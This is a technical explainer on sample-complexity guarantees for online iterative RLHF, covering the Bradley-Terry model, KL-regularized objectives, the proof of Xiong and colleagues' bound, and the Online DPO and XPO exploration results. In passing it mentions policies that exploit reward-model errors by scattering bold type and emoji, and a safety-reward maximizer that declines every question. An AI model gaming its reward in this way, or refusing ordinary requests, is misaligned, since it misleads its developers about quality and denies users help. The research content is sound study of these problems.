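# Sample-complexity guarantees for online iterative RLHF and the assumptions behind them

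## The retraining loop and what a guarantee about it promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that people prefer its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use those comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives responses a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Developers can do this once, but in online iterative RLHF they do it repeatedly. The retrained language model produces new responses, people compare them, and developers train both models again on the enlarged data. Theorists have proved how many comparisons this loop needs to produce a language model close to the best attainable, under assumptions about where the comparisons come from.

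The case for repeating the loop came from practice. A reward model learns from responses that the initial language model wrote, and few of those are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, says this is why reward models can lose calibration at high scores, the range that training pushes the language model towards. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the remedy tried at the AI company Anthropic. About once a week, they used their best language model to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and language models.

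To check that the gain did not come only from having more data, they compared two training runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. One run used only the base dataset, mostly responses from early models. The other used equal parts base data, data from rejection sampling (where an earlier reward model picks the best of several responses) and data from the online loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Because two thirds of the data changed at once, the result supports the mixture as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the online data.

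*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, gives a similar account. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The model's developers warn that the reward model quickly loses accuracy unless it is trained on responses from the latest version. Theory papers cite both projects as weekly loops, but at Meta only the annotation was weekly, not the retraining.

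### One round, written down

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) formulates this practice as a mathematical problem. It treats the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible response a given a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed starting model. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw m prompts from a fixed distribution.
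2. For each prompt, draw one response from a first policy and one from a second.
3. Ask a labeller which response is better.
4. Refit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. Compute the next round's policies from the refitted reward model.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative RLHF" only for this batched form, in which m is large because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. In the sequential form, which is easier to analyse, the policy changes after every comparison.

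The fixed prompt distribution is a simplification. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations, so from the second turn on the "prompt" contained text that one of the current models had written.

Step 3 needs a rule for how labels arise. Xiong and colleagues assume a true reward r*, a fixed function that nobody observes directly, and the Bradley-Terry model:

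P(a beats b, given x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal reward, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a larger gap makes the label more predictable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so comparisons can determine r* only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) points out. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change any label probability. This ambiguity does not affect the choice between responses to the same prompt.

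Step 4 is maximum likelihood estimation. Among the reward functions under consideration, it selects the one that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximizing the sum of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons. The proofs generally assume realizability, meaning that r* is one of the functions under consideration.

### The objective and its solution

A policy that only maximized reward would put all its probability on one response per prompt. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, whose maximizer tends to decline every question. Errors in the learned reward make matters worse: Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that scatter bold type and emoji through their answers to please it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.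 The value of a policy becomes

J(π) = E[r*(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The KL weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from π_ref. This setup is a KL-regularized contextual bandit, in which each round consists of one context (the prompt) and one action by the algorithm (the response).

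For any reward function r, the policy with the highest value has a closed form:

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is easy to check. Solve it for r, which gives r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x), and substitute that into the value. At each prompt the value becomes β log Z(x), which no choice of policy affects, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_r). It is largest when that last divergence is zero, so when π = π_r. Write π* for the solution under the true reward. The same substitution shows how much any other policy π̂ loses:

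J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · E[KL(π̂(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))].

This loss is the suboptimality, and it is the quantity that the theorems bound.

This works only if the reference policy stays fixed. Some versions of the loop instead penalize departures from the previous round's policy. If the reward doesn't change, the exponentials multiply, and after k rounds the policy is the one that a penalty weight of β/k would have produced from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues remark that such algorithms in effect optimize the unpenalized reward, since many small steps add up to a large one.

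For example, suppose a prompt has two responses with true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 0.5. The better response wins σ(1) = 73% of comparisons, and the optimal policy picks it with probability σ(1/0.5) = σ(2) = 88%. Now suppose the better response wins only 65 of 100 comparisons. A result this low or lower occurs by chance roughly one time in twenty. Maximum likelihood then estimates the reward gap as log(65/35) = 0.62, and the policy computed from that estimate picks the better response 78% of the time.

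| Policy | Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL penalty | Value | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| From the estimated gap of 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.775 | 0.080 | 0.695 | 0.022 |
| Optimal | 0.88 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.653 | 0.063 |

By this measure, always giving the better response is worse than giving it 88% of the time, because the increase adds more to the penalty than to the reward. In these theorems, "best policy" means best for r* and β together.

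The example also limits how well any reward model can predict labels, since even r* would agree with only 73% of them. Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs they had rated "significantly better" and on 55% of those they had rated "negligibly better" or unsure. Bradley-Terry noise would produce such figures, but so would annotators with stable, conflicting tastes, which a single r* cannot represent.

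The papers use the letter η differently. Xiong and colleagues use it for the KL weight, while Zhao and colleagues use it for the inverse of that weight, 1/β. Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments at η = 0.1, which in the example above would make the policy choose the better response more than 99.9% of the time. Under Zhao and colleagues' convention, η = 0.1 means β = 10, and the policy would choose the better response 52% of the time. Xiong and colleagues also use β for the width of a confidence bound, but here it always means the weight on the penalty.

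### From regret to a number of comparisons

A single run of the loop produces a sequence of policies π_1, …, π_T. Regret adds up their suboptimality:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)].

Regret would grow in proportion to T if the policies never improved, so a proof of learning shows that it grows more slowly. For example, Chi and colleagues report an algorithm whose regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for ordinary bandits, in which the algorithm sees a numerical reward after each action.

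Suppose that Regret(T) ≤ C√T, with one comparison per round. Dividing by T shows that the average suboptimality is at most C/√T, and at least one policy in the sequence must be as good as the average. Once T reaches C²/ε², the run therefore contains a policy whose suboptimality is at most ε, so C²/ε² is a bound on the sample complexity, the number of comparisons that suffices for accuracy ε. Halving ε quadruples this number. If regret grew only like C log T, about C/ε comparisons would suffice, up to a logarithmic factor, and halving ε would roughly double the number. These guarantees hold with high probability over the random draw of prompts, responses and labels, since an unlucky set of labels can mislead any method.

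The averaging argument shows that at least one round of the run produces a good policy, but it doesn't identify which one. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy that does best on a validation set, which requires some further evaluation. Picking a round at random also works, but the guarantee is weaker because only the expected suboptimality equals the average over the rounds.

Guarantees also differ in whose suboptimality the sum counts. Each comparison involves two policies, and the second may be there only to make the comparison informative. Xiong and colleagues bound both the regret of the first policy alone and the average over the pair. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) draws the second response from π_ref in every round and bounds the regret of the first policy only, although a labeller reads both responses.

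### Offline, online and hybrid learning

In offline learning the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, and in online learning the algorithm can request new ones during training. The distinction concerns only the labels. Developers often run step 5 with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that generates new responses throughout training and scores them with the reward model. Xiong and colleagues classify this as offline learning if the reward model stays frozen, because no person judges the new responses. More training then can't correct errors in the reward model. Offline guarantees therefore depend on coverage, which is how well the existing comparisons determine the reward of responses the policy may later choose.

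Bai and colleagues note that they use "online" in yet another sense, since they trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to update the same one. This makes little difference to the theory because they still collected new human labels in every round.

Hybrid learning starts from an existing dataset and then adds online comparisons. Xiong and colleagues took Llama 2 as their example, with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons at the start and about 1.4 million that Meta collected during training. Their hybrid theorem assumes that the offline dataset is large enough that the online data does not greatly outnumber it, and they defend this assumption by pointing out that the two figures are nearly equal. *Llama 2* reports matching counts, with 1,418,091 comparisons collected by Meta out of 2,919,326 in total. But the two sets may not be equally informative about the policy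 being trained, because more than a million of the open-source comparisons come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and so concern texts that no version of the Llama 2 chat model wrote.

### From dueling bandits to the KL-regularized loop

The theory is older than chat models. In the dueling bandit problem, which Yue and colleagues studied in 2012, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options from a set and observes only which one wins. Preference-based reinforcement learning extended the idea to problems with states and sequences of actions. Work from 2020 and 2021 dealt with state spaces small enough to list, and Chen and colleagues gave the first results for large ones in 2022. Most of this research sought the policy that maximizes reward without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues object that developers of language models don't train that policy.

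In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues included the KL penalty in the objective and proved bounds for the offline, online and hybrid settings. Their sample complexity still scaled as 1/ε², as in older theory. A year later, Zhao and colleagues showed that the penalty itself can reduce this to 1/ε when ε is small. This line of research is still active. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses a different preference model, while *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026) keeps Bradley-Terry and one fixed reward function.

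These theorems measure error as distance from r*, and they assume that every label in every round comes from the same r*. They can be read as showing that the loop corrects itself. The reward model may be badly wrong at the start, but new labels follow the policy wherever it moves, and the errors there shrink. Bai and colleagues had already proposed much the same idea as a hypothesis, without a theorem. They suggested that better policies yield data at the top of the score range, which repairs the reward model there and allows still better policies. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the labels did all come from one reward function, because a frozen reward model with 13 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. Real people's preferences may not fit any single reward function, and they may shift as people use the model that their own comparisons helped to train. What must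 be true of the comparisons, and of the people making them, for a bound of this kind to show that fresh feedback keeps correcting a flawed reward model?

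## How the basic sample bound is proved

Xiong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the loop to produce a policy with suboptimality at most ε. The reward depends on d features, and γ measures how informative a label is in the least informative case. The proof first bounds a policy's suboptimality in terms of errors in the fitted reward. It then shows that the labels keep those errors small on comparisons already made, and that only a limited number of later comparisons can differ much from the earlier ones.

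### A reward with d unknown weights

The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features:

r*(x,a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,a)⟩.

The feature vector φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers describing response a to prompt x, and θ* is a list of d unknown weights. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Feature vectors have Euclidean norm at most 1 and θ* has norm at most B, so rewards are at most B in absolute value. Fitting a reward model means estimating the d weights. The assumption includes realizability, meaning that the true reward has exactly this form.

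In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take φ for a language model to be the network without its last layer, so the comparisons determine only that layer. They acknowledge that OpenAI let the other layers change too when it developed InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. When they extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, it gains a term that does not shrink with more comparisons, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

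The Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, so the proof needs only the difference vector z = φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²) to represent the two responses in a comparison. Their reward gap is ⟨θ*, z⟩, and the first response is preferred with probability σ(⟨θ*, z⟩).

### From reward errors to lost value

Let r̂ be the fitted reward and π̂ the policy that is optimal for it. Adding and subtracting r̂ in the definition of value gives

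J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β · E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)].

The first term is how much the fitted reward underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is how much it overrates the learned policy's responses. The KL term appears because π̂ is optimal under r̂, so any other policy does worse under r̂ by β times the divergence between the two. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learned policy simply maximizes r̂, and we know only that the corresponding term is at most zero.

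With linear rewards the two error terms combine into one:

⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(x,π̂) − φ(x,π*)⟩, averaged over prompts,

where φ(x,π) is the average feature vector of the responses that π gives to x. An error that affects both policies' responses equally cancels out.

In the two-response example from the previous section, the true gap was 1, the estimated gap was 0.62 and β was 0.5. The error in the gap is therefore 0.38, and the two policies' probabilities of picking the better response differ by 0.106. The product of these is 0.040. Subtracting the KL term, 0.018, leaves 0.022, which is the suboptimality given in that section's table.

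Xiong and colleagues keep the KL term to the end of the proof as a bonus but never use it to lower the number of comparisons, so β does not appear in d²/(γ²ε²). Zhao and colleagues get faster rates by exploiting the KL penalty.

### How far the labels determine the weights

The proof next uses a lemma about maximum likelihood that compares the curvature of the likelihood with its slope at the true weights. Zhu and colleagues prove this lemma in full.

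For a comparison with reward gap u, the curvature is

σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)).

The curvature is also the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched and falls towards zero as the gap grows. The better response wins 99.3% of comparisons at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many labels. The constant γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the curvature at a gap of B, the worst case the proof allows for.

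The slope at θ* is a sum over comparisons, in which each difference vector z is multiplied by a residual: the label, coded 0 or 1, minus the probability that θ* assigns to it. If the labels really come from θ*, each residual has mean zero, and over n comparisons they largely cancel. A small slope together with a curvature of at least γ means that the maximum of the likelihood must lie near θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

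‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²), where Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here C is an unspecified constant and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix Σ invertible. The square of the left-hand side is the sum of the squared errors in the fitted reward gaps over all comparisons made, plus a small term from λ. This sum stays near d/γ² as comparisons accumulate, so the average squared error per comparison falls like d/(γ²n).

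The formula for γ should generally use 2B, because two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by a vector of length 2, so the assumptions allow reward gaps up to 2B. Zhu and colleagues use B in their lemma, but their appendix derives 2B. Xiong and colleagues also use B, which is correct only if no two responses to a prompt can differ in reward by more than B.

The square on γ also comes partly from the proof method. The proof bounds every residual by 1, but when a label is nearly certain, its residual has a variance of only about γ. If every comparison had a gap of B, standard large-sample theory would give an average squared error of about d/(γn), which at B = 5 is smaller than the proved bound by a factor of 150.

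### The pooling step

In round t the loop refits the weights to the labels from all earlier rounds. Xiong and colleagues apply the lemma to that whole collection at once. They divide the sum in Σ by the batch size m, so that each batch counts as one average comparison, and obtain for every round

‖θ_t − θ*‖_Σ ≤ b, with b ≈ √(d/(γ²m)).

The proof can pool labels across rounds because the same θ* appears in this inequality for every t. A label from round 1 and a label from round 600 both count as evidence about the same d coordinates of θ*.

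Comparisons can be pooled across rounds even if they differ from one round to the next. As the policies change, so do the responses that people compare, and earlier labels may influence which pairs come later. Zhu and colleagues prove the lemma for pairs chosen in advance, with independent labels. For pairs chosen along the way, bandit theory has versions of the lemma that condition on everything that came before each residual, with an extra logarithmic factor in the bound.

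Pooling requires that the probability of each outcome, given the prompt and the two responses, be σ(⟨θ*, z⟩) with the same θ* in every round. Otherwise the residuals do not average to zero, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

Suppose people compare the same pair in two equally large rounds, and the reward gap is 1 in the first round and 0 in the second. One response wins 73% of comparisons in the first round and 50% in the second, or 62% overall, so maximum likelihood estimates a gap of 0.47, which is wrong for both rounds. Collecting ten times as many labels would only concentrate the estimate more tightly around 0.47, while the error calculated from the formula for b would shrink.

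### Why new comparisons can't keep surprising the model

The lemma limits errors on comparisons that people have already made. A new policy produces new ones. For a new difference vector z, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨θ̂ − θ*, z⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · ‖z‖_Σ⁻¹.

The second factor is the uncertainty of z, also known as its elliptical potential. It depends only on which comparisons came before, not on their labels. If all k earlier comparisons had the same unit difference vector, the uncertainty is 1/√(λ + k) in that direction and still 1/√λ in any perpendicular direction.

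Zhu and colleagues show how much this matters with an example. Responses A, B, C and D have true rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and A and B share a feature that C and D lack. People compare A with B n − 1 times, and B with C once. B is worse than C but wins that comparison with probability 27%. When B wins, maximum likelihood treats the shared feature as valuable, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks A or B, which loses at least 1.0 relative to D. Further comparisons of A with B contain no information about the shared feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

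The elliptical potential lemma limits how often an algorithm can encounter a direction with high uncertainty. Adding zzᵀ to Σ multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + ‖z‖²_Σ⁻¹, so a comparison whose uncertainty exceeds 1 at least doubles the determinant. After n vectors of length at most 1, the determinant is at most (λ + n/d)^d, which grows roughly as n^d. Since k doublings multiply the determinant by 2^k, there can be only about d of them, up to logarithmic factors.

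*Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) shows that the number of comparisons with uncertainty above 1 is at most (2d/log 2) · log(1 + 1/(λ log 2)), however long the run lasts. With d = 100 and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,440.

The lemma is much older than RLHF. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) describes it as a key component in the analysis of linear bandits, where an algorithm sees a numerical reward that is linear in known features. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) calls it a standard tool. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that the lemma is tight even in one dimension, so proofs that use it in the usual way keep some logarithmic factors.

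Xiong and colleagues remark that their analysis extends beyond linear rewards if the eluder dimension replaces d. For a class of reward functions, this is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on that one. For linear functions, the eluder dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

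*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that for one-layer neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the eluder dimension is at least of order ε^(−(d−1)), where d is the number of inputs. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a regret bound containing such a quantity can grow faster than the number of rounds, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

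Part of the problem is the measure itself, which the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls overly pessimistic because a different algorithm does better on a single ReLU unit. But the 2021 paper also proves that any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in d to find the best policy for one-layer ReLU networks. The extension is therefore mainly useful for reward classes that are already close to linear.

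### The second policy, or enhancer

Each round needs two policies to produce the pairs. In Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, the main agent π¹ is the optimal policy for the current fitted reward. The second policy π², which they call the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparisons informative.

Its role follows from a difficulty in the proof. The value decomposition and the pooling step together show that the main agent's suboptimality is at most

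b · E‖φ(x,π¹) − φ(x,π*)‖_Σ⁻¹.

The proof involves the uncertainty of a comparison between the main agent and the best policy. The loop can't make that comparison because the best policy is unknown, and the elliptical potential lemma covers only comparisons that the loop makes.

The enhancer stands in for π*. Among all policies π′ that satisfy

β · KL(π′ ‖ π¹) ≤ b · ‖φ(x,π′) − φ(x,π¹)‖_Σ⁻¹, averaged over prompts,

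the algorithm chooses the one whose comparison with π¹ is most uncertain. Xiong and colleagues explain the constraint as a trade: the distance from the main agent must be worth the information gained.

The proof relies on π* satisfying the constraint with high probability. Because π* is at least as good as the main agent, the left-hand side of the value decomposition is at least zero. The KL term therefore can't exceed the reward errors, which are at most b times the uncertainty, so π* satisfies the constraint and is among the candidates. The enhancer π² is the most uncertain candidate, so it is at least as uncertain relative to π¹ as π* is. This lets the proof replace the unknown π* with π², whose responses people actually compare.

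Zhu and colleagues earlier suggested asking people to compare whichever pair of responses is most uncertain. Without a KL limit, that rule could fill the comparisons with strange responses that no good policy would give. The KL limit tightens as uncertainty falls and brings the enhancer's value towards that of the best policy, so a regret bound can count both policies.

### Adding up the comparisons

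Write ψ_t for the average uncertainty of the comparisons in round t. The elliptical potential lemma then gives

Σ_t log(1 + ψ_t²) ≤ d · log(1 + T/(λd)), up to constants.

At least one of the T terms is no larger than their average. Once T is about d log T, the average is roughly constant, so some round t₀ has an uncertainty of about 1. Two concentration arguments, one for prompts and one for the matrix Σ, allow the proof to move between averages over sampled data and true averages at the cost of constant factors. In round t₀ the suboptimality is therefore at most about b, which is √(d/(γ²m)). Setting this equal to ε gives

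- a batch size of m = d/(γ²ε²),
- a number of rounds T of about d log d,
- a total of mT ≈ d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithms.

The number of rounds does not depend on ε. The rounds are used to cover the d directions, and larger batches give greater accuracy. With one comparison per round, the same argument gives regret of about d√T/γ, and hence the same total number of labels. Up to logarithmic factors, large batches therefore need no more labels than updating after every comparison, and they require far fewer retrainings.

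Theorem 2 covers the hybrid case, in which a good offline dataset makes the enhancer unnecessary. The reference policy supplies the second response in every round, and the proof splits the comparison between π¹ and π* into two parts, each measured against π_ref. People compare π¹ with π_ref in every round, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the first part. They never compare π* with π_ref online, so the proof relies on the offline data to estimate the difference in their rewards. If the offline and online datasets are about equally large, the total sample size is (d² + d·C²)/(γ²ε²), where C measures how poorly the offline data cover the difference between π* and π_ref. When C is below √d, offline data do about as well as active exploration. Xiong and colleagues call this bound conservative because it ignores any coverage the online comparisons add.

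### The bound in numbers

With d = 100 features, accuracy ε = 0.1, B = 1 and every unspecified constant set to 1, γ = 0.197 and each batch needs about 260,000 comparisons. The paper sets T, the number of batches, to the smallest n with n ≥ d log n. Literally, that is n = 1, because log 1 = 0, but the proof needs the larger solution, which is about 650. Over 650 batches, the total is about 170 million comparisons. The table repeats the calculation for other limits on the reward gap. The rows for 2 and 10 apply to B = 1 and B = 5 if gaps can reach 2B.

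| Largest reward gap | Better response wins at that gap | γ | Comparisons per batch | Comparisons in 650 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 260,000 | 170 million |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 910,000 | 590 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 230 million | 150 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 4.9 trillion | 3,200 trillion |

The first row requires 120 times as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 and, at one round a week, would take more than twelve years. A hundred features is also few compared with the thousands in the last layer of a large language model. With d = 4,000, the first row's total would be about 440 billion comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If so, the effective d could be far smaller, but nobody can determine it from the architecture alone.

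The theorem gives a sample size that suffices for every problem satisfying its assumptions, including the hardest arrangement of features and gaps, and the proof uses loose bounds at several steps. The result therefore doesn't show that Meta collected too little data, and a developer can't use it to set a labelling budget.

The formula also doesn't account for some easy cases. If rewards span at most 1 and β is at least 1.25, then by Hoeffding's lemma the untrained reference policy is already within 0.1 of the best one. No comparisons are needed, but the formula still gives 170 million.

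How the bound scales is more useful than its size. Halving ε or doubling d quadruples the total, up to logarithms. Part of this growth reflects real difficulty. For the offline problem without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(d/n) on every problem, so the number of samples needed must grow at least in proportion to d/ε². The dependence on γ also suggests that comparisons between responses of similar quality give more information about the size of a reward gap than comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain.

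### What the theorem leaves to be supplied

The guarantee applies to some round t₀, and the total excludes any labels used to pick the best of the roughly 650 policies on validation data. In the linear model, an algorithm could avoid using these labels by returning the policy from the round with the lowest computed uncertainty, because the bound holds separately for each round.

Xiong and colleagues also assume an exact policy optimizer, a procedure that turns any reward function into its optimal policy for every prompt. The formula for that policy is simple, but generating responses from it is hard. One exact method draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. Xiong and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between the average response and the best one, this method accepts about one response in 22,000. Developers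 use approximate training methods instead, and the theorem has no term for their error. To choose the enhancer, the algorithm must also maximize uncertainty over a constrained set of policies, which the assumed optimizer does not do.

That maximization also requires a measure of uncertainty. For a linear reward, this is ‖z‖_Σ⁻¹, which can be computed directly. No such formula exists for a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues describe estimating its uncertainty as an open problem that practitioners handle with heuristics, such as measuring the disagreement among five separately trained reward models. The linear theorem does not cover a loop that uses these heuristics. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) later showed that the KL penalty makes deliberately seeking uncertainty unnecessary in some settings, by proving guarantees for algorithms that sample directly according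 to the fitted preferences.

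## How the algorithms obtain informative comparisons

The enhancer picks an uncertain comparison in each round, but nobody can compute the enhancer exactly for a neural network. Many practical versions of the loop therefore omit it and draw both responses from the current policy, collect the label and train again. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail for a very long time.

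### When the current policy never produces the better response

Their result concerns Online DPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy into one step. The formula for the optimal policy gives r(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, so a policy can stand in for a reward function in the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Training minimizes

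L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − β log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)]),

where a⁺ is the winner of a comparison and a⁻ the loser. Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to the data and minimizes this loss again.

Proposition 2.1 uses one prompt with two responses, whose true rewards are 1 and ½. The reference policy π_ref picks the better response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). The algorithm chooses between only two policies, π_ref and the optimal policy π*.

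1. Training starts at π_ref. With probability (1 − p)², both draws are the worse response.
2. A label on two copies of the same response carries no information. The two terms inside the loss cancel, and the loss is log 2 for every policy. The reference policy is therefore still a minimizer, and the proof lets the algorithm keep it. Real training would behave the same way, because the gradient is zero and a model that starts at π_ref stays there.
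3. The next round is then a repeat of the one before. Over 1/(2p) rounds, which is ½·exp(1/(8β)), the better response fails to appear with probability of about 37%.
4. All this time the policy has a value of about ½. Always giving the better response would earn a reward of 1 and pay a penalty of β·log(1/p) = 1/8, for a value of 7/8.

The proposition gives a lower bound of 1/8 on the suboptimality in each of these rounds. For small β, the suboptimality is close to 3/8.

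| β | How often the reference policy picks the better response | Rounds that Online DPO can spend at least 1/8 below the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

When the better response finally appears next to the worse one, it loses 38% of the time, and after a loss the algorithm has to wait for the better response to appear again. Larger batches don't help, because only the total number of pairs matters. Weights this small occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites a best value of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT.

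The exponential growth arises because Xie and colleagues make the reference policy less likely to pick the better response as β shrinks, so that the KL penalty for switching to that response is always exactly 1/8. If the reference policy picked the better response once in 518 draws at every β, the wait would always be about 260 rounds. A smaller β makes rarer responses worth finding, because the penalty for moving to a response of probability p is only β·log(1/p), but it doesn't make a response of a given probability harder to find. The result therefore matters most if developers want responses that the starting model almost never gives, such as the novel and correct proofs that Xie and colleagues mention. If the starting model already gives good responses now and then, passive exploration will find them.

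### Optimism as a change to the DPO loss

The usual remedy in bandit theory is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function consistent with the data. The policy then earns a high reward if that function is right, and otherwise produces comparisons that reveal the error. Nobody can list all the reward functions consistent with the data for a large neural network, so several groups instead fit the reward with a bonus that favours functions under which the best policy would have a high value.

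Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show how to compute this bonus from the policy alone. The value of the best policy under a reward r is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Since comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift, Cen and colleagues fix the shift by requiring that some chosen policy, the calibration policy π_cal, has an average reward of zero. Now take the identity r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x) and average both sides over responses from π_cal. The left side is zero, which leaves

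best value under r = −β · E[log π_r(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x)], with a drawn from π_cal.

The best value achievable under a reward function is high exactly when that function's optimal policy gives low probability to the calibration policy's responses. log π_ref(a|x) does not change during training, so the bonus only has to include log π(a|x).

Xie and colleagues reach the same kind of bonus by a different route, which treats each token of a response as a separate action. Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and a second response ã from π_ref. It then minimizes

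L_XPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ã|x),

where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. They describe this as a one-line change to existing code.

In the two-response example, suppose the first round again pairs the worse response with itself. The DPO part of the loss is the same for both policies, but the bonus term is lower for π*, which almost never gives the worse response. XPO therefore switches to π* after one round. From then on, the first response is nearly always better than the second, so almost every label is informative.

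Theorem 3.1 shows that about C_cov · log|Π| / ε² comparisons suffice for suboptimality ε. The bound also contains logarithms and a factor exponential in the range of rewards, but nothing exponential in 1/β. Here Π is the class of policies that training can reach and |Π| is its size. The theorem assumes that π* belongs to Π and that no policy in Π gives a response a probability too far from the reference policy's. The remaining quantity, C_cov, is the coverability of the class. For one prompt it is

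C_cov = min over μ of max over π in Π and responses a of π(a)/μ(a),

where μ can be any distribution over responses. The algorithm doesn't need to know the best μ, which appears only in the proof. The minimum also has a simple form: for each response, take the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and add these up. In the two-response example the sum is just under 2 at every β. Had the proof used π_ref in place of the best μ, the corresponding number would be 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01.

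Coverability can still be very large. If Π contains, for each of a million responses, a policy that gives that response almost every time, then C_cov is almost a million. Xie and colleagues point out that it can be much smaller when the policies in Π are random or resemble one another, but the theorem doesn't give its value for an actual language model. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of L_XPO. The bonus makes this loss non-convex in general, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β approaches zero.

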